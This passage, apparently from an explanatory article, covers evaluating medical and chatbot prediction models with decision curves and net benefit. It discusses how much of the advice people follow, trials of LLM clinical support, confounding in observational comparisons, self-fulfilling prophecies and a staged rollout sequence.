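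Full decision analysis requires extra data, and Vickers and colleagues (2008) give two other reasons why few medical researchers used it to judge tests and models. Its mathematics can be hard to explain to doctors, and it works poorly with predictions on a continuous scale. Decision curves largely avoid these problems. For a single yes-or-no decision with one outcome, they leave out little that a full analysis would capture, because the right threshold already reflects the utilities. They leave out much more when timing matters or one event leads to another.

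### Choosing between fixed costs and a range

Fixed costs are better than a range when people have already settled the values, for example when a health service has agreed to offer a drug to patients whose risk is at least 10%.

Sometimes the payoffs are known. Suppose a shop's chatbot can answer a customer's question or pass it to staff. A wrong answer costs the shop £30 in refunds, and passing on a question costs £6 in wages. If p is the probability that the chatbot's answer is right, it should answer when (1 − p) × £30 is less than £6, which means when p is above 80%. The cost of passing on a question comes from the shop's accounts, so there is less reason to vary it.

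A user can also state a preference. Someone who would accept nine needless trips to avoid one missed emergency needs advice that works well at a threshold of 10%, whatever other people want. Dagan, Cohen-Stavi and colleagues (2019), in *Translating clinical trial results into personalized recommendations by considering multiple outcomes*, propose a similar approach to intensive blood pressure treatment, weighting its benefits and harms by their subjective severity.

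A range is better when the values are unknown, vary between users or are in dispute. *Preference based antithrombotic therapy in atrial fibrillation* reviews eight studies of 890 patients and finds that patients differed greatly in the risk of stroke at which they would prefer warfarin to aspirin. In six of the studies, fewer patients would take warfarin than a guideline recommended. An evaluator who took fixed costs from the guideline would have marked down advice that suited many of these patients.

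An evaluator can also combine the two approaches by fixing the ratios between different questions' costs and varying their overall level. With UtilityBench, the evaluator would multiply every L by the same number, from perhaps a quarter to four, and plot each model's average utility. A wrong drug dose would still count for more than a mistake about cocktails, but readers could see whether the best model changes if all errors are more or less harmful than Lei and colleagues assumed. *DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests, similarly recommends finding the utility values at which the preferred action changes, instead of relying on a single set of values.

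## Testing what happens when people act on the advice

The tests in the previous sections score the advice itself. For example, the ChatGPT Health test used written descriptions of patients, so it couldn't show whether real patients would follow advice to go to hospital. A decision curve has the same limitation. It assumes that people follow the advice, that acting helps everyone with the outcome about equally, and that using the model doesn't change the outcomes that evaluators use to judge it.

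### When people follow only some of the advice

Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain consult a chatbot, and 100 of them need treatment tonight. Everyone has a threshold of 10% and a plan before asking.

| Own plan | Chatbot's advice | Need treatment | Don't need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Go | 55 | 117 |
| Go | Wait | 15 | 63 |
| Wait | Go | 25 | 45 |
| Wait | Wait | 5 | 675 |

Without the chatbot, 70 of every 1,000 people go to hospital and need treatment, and another 180 go but don't need it. The net benefit is 70 − 180/9 = 50 per 1,000. The chatbot's advice has a net benefit of 80 − 162/9 = 62 per 1,000, so a decision curve would show a gain of 12. The actual gain depends on what people do when the advice differs from their plan.

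| Response to advice that differs from the plan | Needed trips | Needless trips | Net benefit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows it | 80 | 162 | 62 | +12 |
| Half follow it | 75 | 171 | 56 | +6 |
| All follow "wait", a fifth follow "go" | 60 | 126 | 46 | −4 |
| All follow "go", nobody follows "wait" | 95 | 225 | 70 | +20 |

If people are as likely to follow advice to go to hospital as advice to wait, the gain shrinks in proportion to the share who follow it. If they readily accept reassurance but resist going to hospital, the chatbot does more harm than good. People can also do better than the chatbot by ignoring some of its advice. Of the 78 who planned to go and were told to wait, 15 (19%) need treatment, so at a threshold of 10% they should ignore that advice.

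### Studies of people using language models

Chatbots lose much of their accuracy when ordinary people use them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

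On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively. The control group named relevant conditions more often than the people using the models and chose the right course of action about as often.

Some of the loss came from users leaving out important details, which happened in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but many users didn't include it in their final answer. Exam-style questions and simulated patients didn't predict these failures.

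The models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The study also scored the chosen action only as right or wrong, so it doesn't show how the chatbots affected the balance between missed emergencies and needless trips.

Doctors benefit more from the advice, but not as much as they could. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer multiple-choice questions about skin disease, first alone and then with the chance to change their answers after seeing the answer and sources from a language model system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, and that physicians would have reached 94% if they had accepted all its correct advice and rejected all its wrong advice.

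| | Physician saw a supporting source | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's correct answer after a wrong one | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Kept a correct answer when CORA was wrong | 34.8% | 92.0% |

Sources that seemed to support the answer made physicians more willing to accept it, whether or not it was right. The second row comes from only 48 decisions, so the exact figures are uncertain. There was also no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

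A randomised study had a similar result. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 US physicians to write treatment plans for cases that doctors had referred to specialists. Each physician worked on some cases without AI, some with GPT-5.4 and some with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, but the plans still scored below those of leading models working alone. The physicians often left out useful suggestions from GPT-5.4. Adding these suggestions to their plans would have produced better results than either the physicians or the model achieved.

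### Trials with real patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. The researchers randomly gave a language model to about half of the 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. The model checked their notes and warned of possible mistakes. Reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in this group as better. But treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of its patients, compared with 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated effect of the model was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more.

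Low uptake may be one reason the effect was small. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% fully and 57.3% partly, and the experts thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

The model cost about $0.04 per patient. If it prevents 5 failures per 1,000 patients, the model fees come to $8 per failure prevented, so a clinic could reasonably use it without waiting for a statistically significant result. But the trial was too small to rule out rare serious harms.

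Clinicians may also follow the wrong part of the advice. In a review of 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of these reached the final notes. The system fully removed a risk from the clinician's original notes in 118 cases.

Advice to patients can change what their doctors do. In *Directional AI Advice*, an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offered a chatbot to randomly chosen patients at a Chinese hospital before their appointments. The chatbot usually warned about the risks of medicines but recommended tests without reservation. Only 17% of patients who got the offer used it. The offer reduced the share of visits with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with a test by 2.7 points, from 23%.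 For patients who used the chatbot, the estimated effects were a fall of 27 points in prescriptions and a rise of 16 points in tests. Chen and colleagues don't claim that patients were better off, because some of the prescriptions avoided may have been useful and some of the extra tests unnecessary.

Evaluators need to record what people do, because people don't always follow advice they like. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. They preferred advice from ChatGPT-5.5 to advice from another person, but neither kind of advice changed how they divided the money.

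### Predicting who would gain from treatment

Even if everyone follows the advice, the people at highest risk may not gain the most from acting. Kerr and colleagues point out that the net benefit formula assumes the same expected benefit for everyone with the outcome, whatever their predicted risk.

Risk is a good guide to who should be treated if treatment removes the same share of everyone's risk. The heart drug in the first section, for example, was worth taking at any risk above 10%. But if the drug prevented one heart attack in five for some people and none for others, two people with the same 10% risk would need opposite advice.

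*From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for lung cancer patients with fast-growing tumours. A doctor might decide not to give these patients palliative radiotherapy, assuming they won't live long enough to benefit. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the doctor would withhold it from the patients it helps most.

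Vickers, Kattan and Sargent (2007), in *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials*, adapt net benefit to models that predict how much each patient would gain:

net benefit = reduction in event rate − share of patients treated × T.

Here T is the smallest reduction in risk for which a patient would accept treatment. Someone who requires a reduction of at least 5 percentage points considers the event, such as a cancer recurrence, 20 times as bad as the treatment. The formula counts the harm of treatment for everyone treated, including those it helps.

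The method needs data from a randomised trial. The evaluator uses the model to predict each patient's gain from treatment and recommends treatment if the predicted gain is above T. The evaluator keeps only the patients whose random assignment matched the recommendation. Because chance decided who had treatment, these patients' results show what would happen if everyone followed the model.

The researchers applied this approach to chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery, using pooled data from seven trials. The table gives net benefit as the number of recurrences or deaths prevented per 100 patients.

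| T | Treat all | Follow the model | Treat none | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.6 | 6.0 | 0 | Treat all |
| 5% | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0 | Follow the model |
| 10% | −1.4 | 1.3 | 0 | Follow the model |
| 15% | −6.4 | −0.6 | 0 | Treat none |

At a T of 5%, using the model is equivalent to sparing 16 of every 100 patients chemotherapy with no extra recurrences or deaths. At 2%, it is equivalent to one extra recurrence or death for every 143 patients. The difference matters because half of the breast cancer patients in a survey that the article cites would accept further treatment after surgery for a risk reduction of less than 5 percentage points.

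Other researchers have developed similar measures. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* proposes ways to test whether a model correctly ranks patients by how much they would gain from treatment, and whether it accurately predicts the size of those gains. *A threshold-free summary index for quantifying the capacity of covariates* (2019) combines the results for all treatment thresholds into one number, which, like any other average, depends on how much weight each threshold gets.

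Kerr and colleagues recommend separate curves for different groups, but these help only if evaluators know how much treatment benefits each group, which they can't reliably learn from ordinary patient records. Vickers and colleagues in effect reply that evaluators should use trial data, and they agree that a prospective study would be better still. The disagreement is small, since Kerr and Vickers both co-authored Van Calster and colleagues' review, which recommends net benefit.

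### The liver cancer study

Without a randomised trial, comparing patients whose treatment matched a model's advice with those whose treatment didn't can be very misleading. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma*, using 13,614 Korean patients diagnosed with liver cancer between 2008 and 2020. They gave the patients' records and treatment guidelines to ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. The models' recommendations matched the treatment patients had received in 27% to 33% of cases.

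Among patients with early-stage cancer, those whose treatment matched ChatGPT's recommendation had a 26% lower death rate than the others, after adjustment for known differences. Among patients with advanced cancer, those whose treatment matched had a 65% higher death rate. If these differences were effects of the advice, doctors should follow ChatGPT for early-stage cancer and ignore it for advanced cancer.

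But doctors chose the treatments partly according to how ill the patients were, not because of a model's advice. In early disease, ChatGPT often recommended surgery where doctors had used a less demanding treatment, and the patients whose treatment differed from its advice had worse liver function. In advanced disease, the cancer had spread beyond the liver in 62.4% of patients whose treatment matched the advice, compared with 23.7% of the others. A model that correctly recommended palliative care for dying patients would look harmful in this comparison, because those patients would die soon whatever it recommended.

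Yang and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences in several ways, and the pattern remained, but the registry did not record where a tumour was or whether a surgeon could remove it. The researchers attribute the results to differences between patients rather than to the quality of the advice. The study still shows where models and doctors disagree, which could help in choosing cases for a trial.

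### When using a model changes the outcome

If a model predicts that a disease is already present, acting on the prediction doesn't change whether it was right, since a test such as a biopsy doesn't cause the disease. But if a model predicts a future event, acting on the prediction can cause or prevent the event.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) uses the radiotherapy example to show how this can mislead evaluators. Suppose half of patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 25% without it. Doctors used to treat everyone, but now treat only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%.

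| | Before using the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 25% |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Fifteen more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months, yet the model now seems better at predicting survival. Advice can also seem less accurate because it helped. If a chatbot sends someone to hospital in time to prevent respiratory failure, the records contain a hospital visit but no respiratory failure, so the advice looks like a false alarm.

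Good calibration after launch isn't reassuring either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody. They prove that if the model is well calibrated both before and after launch, it has changed treatment only for people on whom treatment has no effect, or for nobody.

These errors can also last. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a rule that denies ECMO, a form of life support that adds oxygen to the blood, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If ECMO improved enough to save some of these patients, nobody would find out, because none of them would receive it.

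### A sequence of tests

An evaluator can test a system in four stages, beginning with those that expose nobody to its advice.

The first test is a decision curve on past data. The rollout should stop if the system does worse than treat all, treat none or people's current decisions at any threshold its intended users are likely to have. Rothblum and Yona call a model "clinically harmful" if it does worse than the better of treat all and treat none at some threshold. If the result is too uncertain, *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* suggests collecting more data before changing practice.

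The second stage is silent running, in which the system produces advice on new cases but nobody sees it. The evaluator compares the advice with what people decided and what happened to them. This shows whether the earlier results hold for current users, including whether the evaluator reweighted them to the right prevalence. The rollout should stop if the advice has a lower net benefit than the decisions people already make. The evaluator should also look separately at cases where the advice and the person's decision differ. In the chest pain example, 19% of the people who planned to go but would have been told to wait by the chatbot needed treatment.

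A chatbot can't ask questions while it runs silently, so developers should also test it with volunteers and realistic scenarios. If volunteers decide no better with the chatbot than without it, developers should fix it before going further. The three models that Bean and colleagues tested would have failed this test.

The third stage is a controlled trial that randomly gives some clinics or clinicians access to the system. Evaluators should compare everyone in the two groups, including people who ignored the advice, so that the result reflects actual uptake. They can then use the formula for treatment effects. If access prevents 5 serious events per 1,000 people but adds 40 hospital visits, it is worthwhile for anyone who would accept at least 8 visits to prevent one event. The rollout should stop if access causes a net loss at thresholds users are likely to have. If the trial finds no clear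 difference, a cheap and apparently safe system may still be worth using, but an expensive or risky one isn't. Trials are rarely large enough to settle questions about very rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that they would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths.

The last stage is monitoring after launch. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend tracking treatments and patients' outcomes, because accuracy alone can mislead. Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead, because other things change at the same time, so a health service could introduce the system gradually and compare clinics that have it with those still waiting. It should withdraw the system if outcomes become worse in the clinics that use it, and investigate if people start following more of its wrong advice. It should also investigate a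 fall in AUROC, but that alone isn't enough reason to withdraw the system, because AUROC can fall when people prevent the events the system predicts. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the service should repeat at least the first two stages before using the new version.
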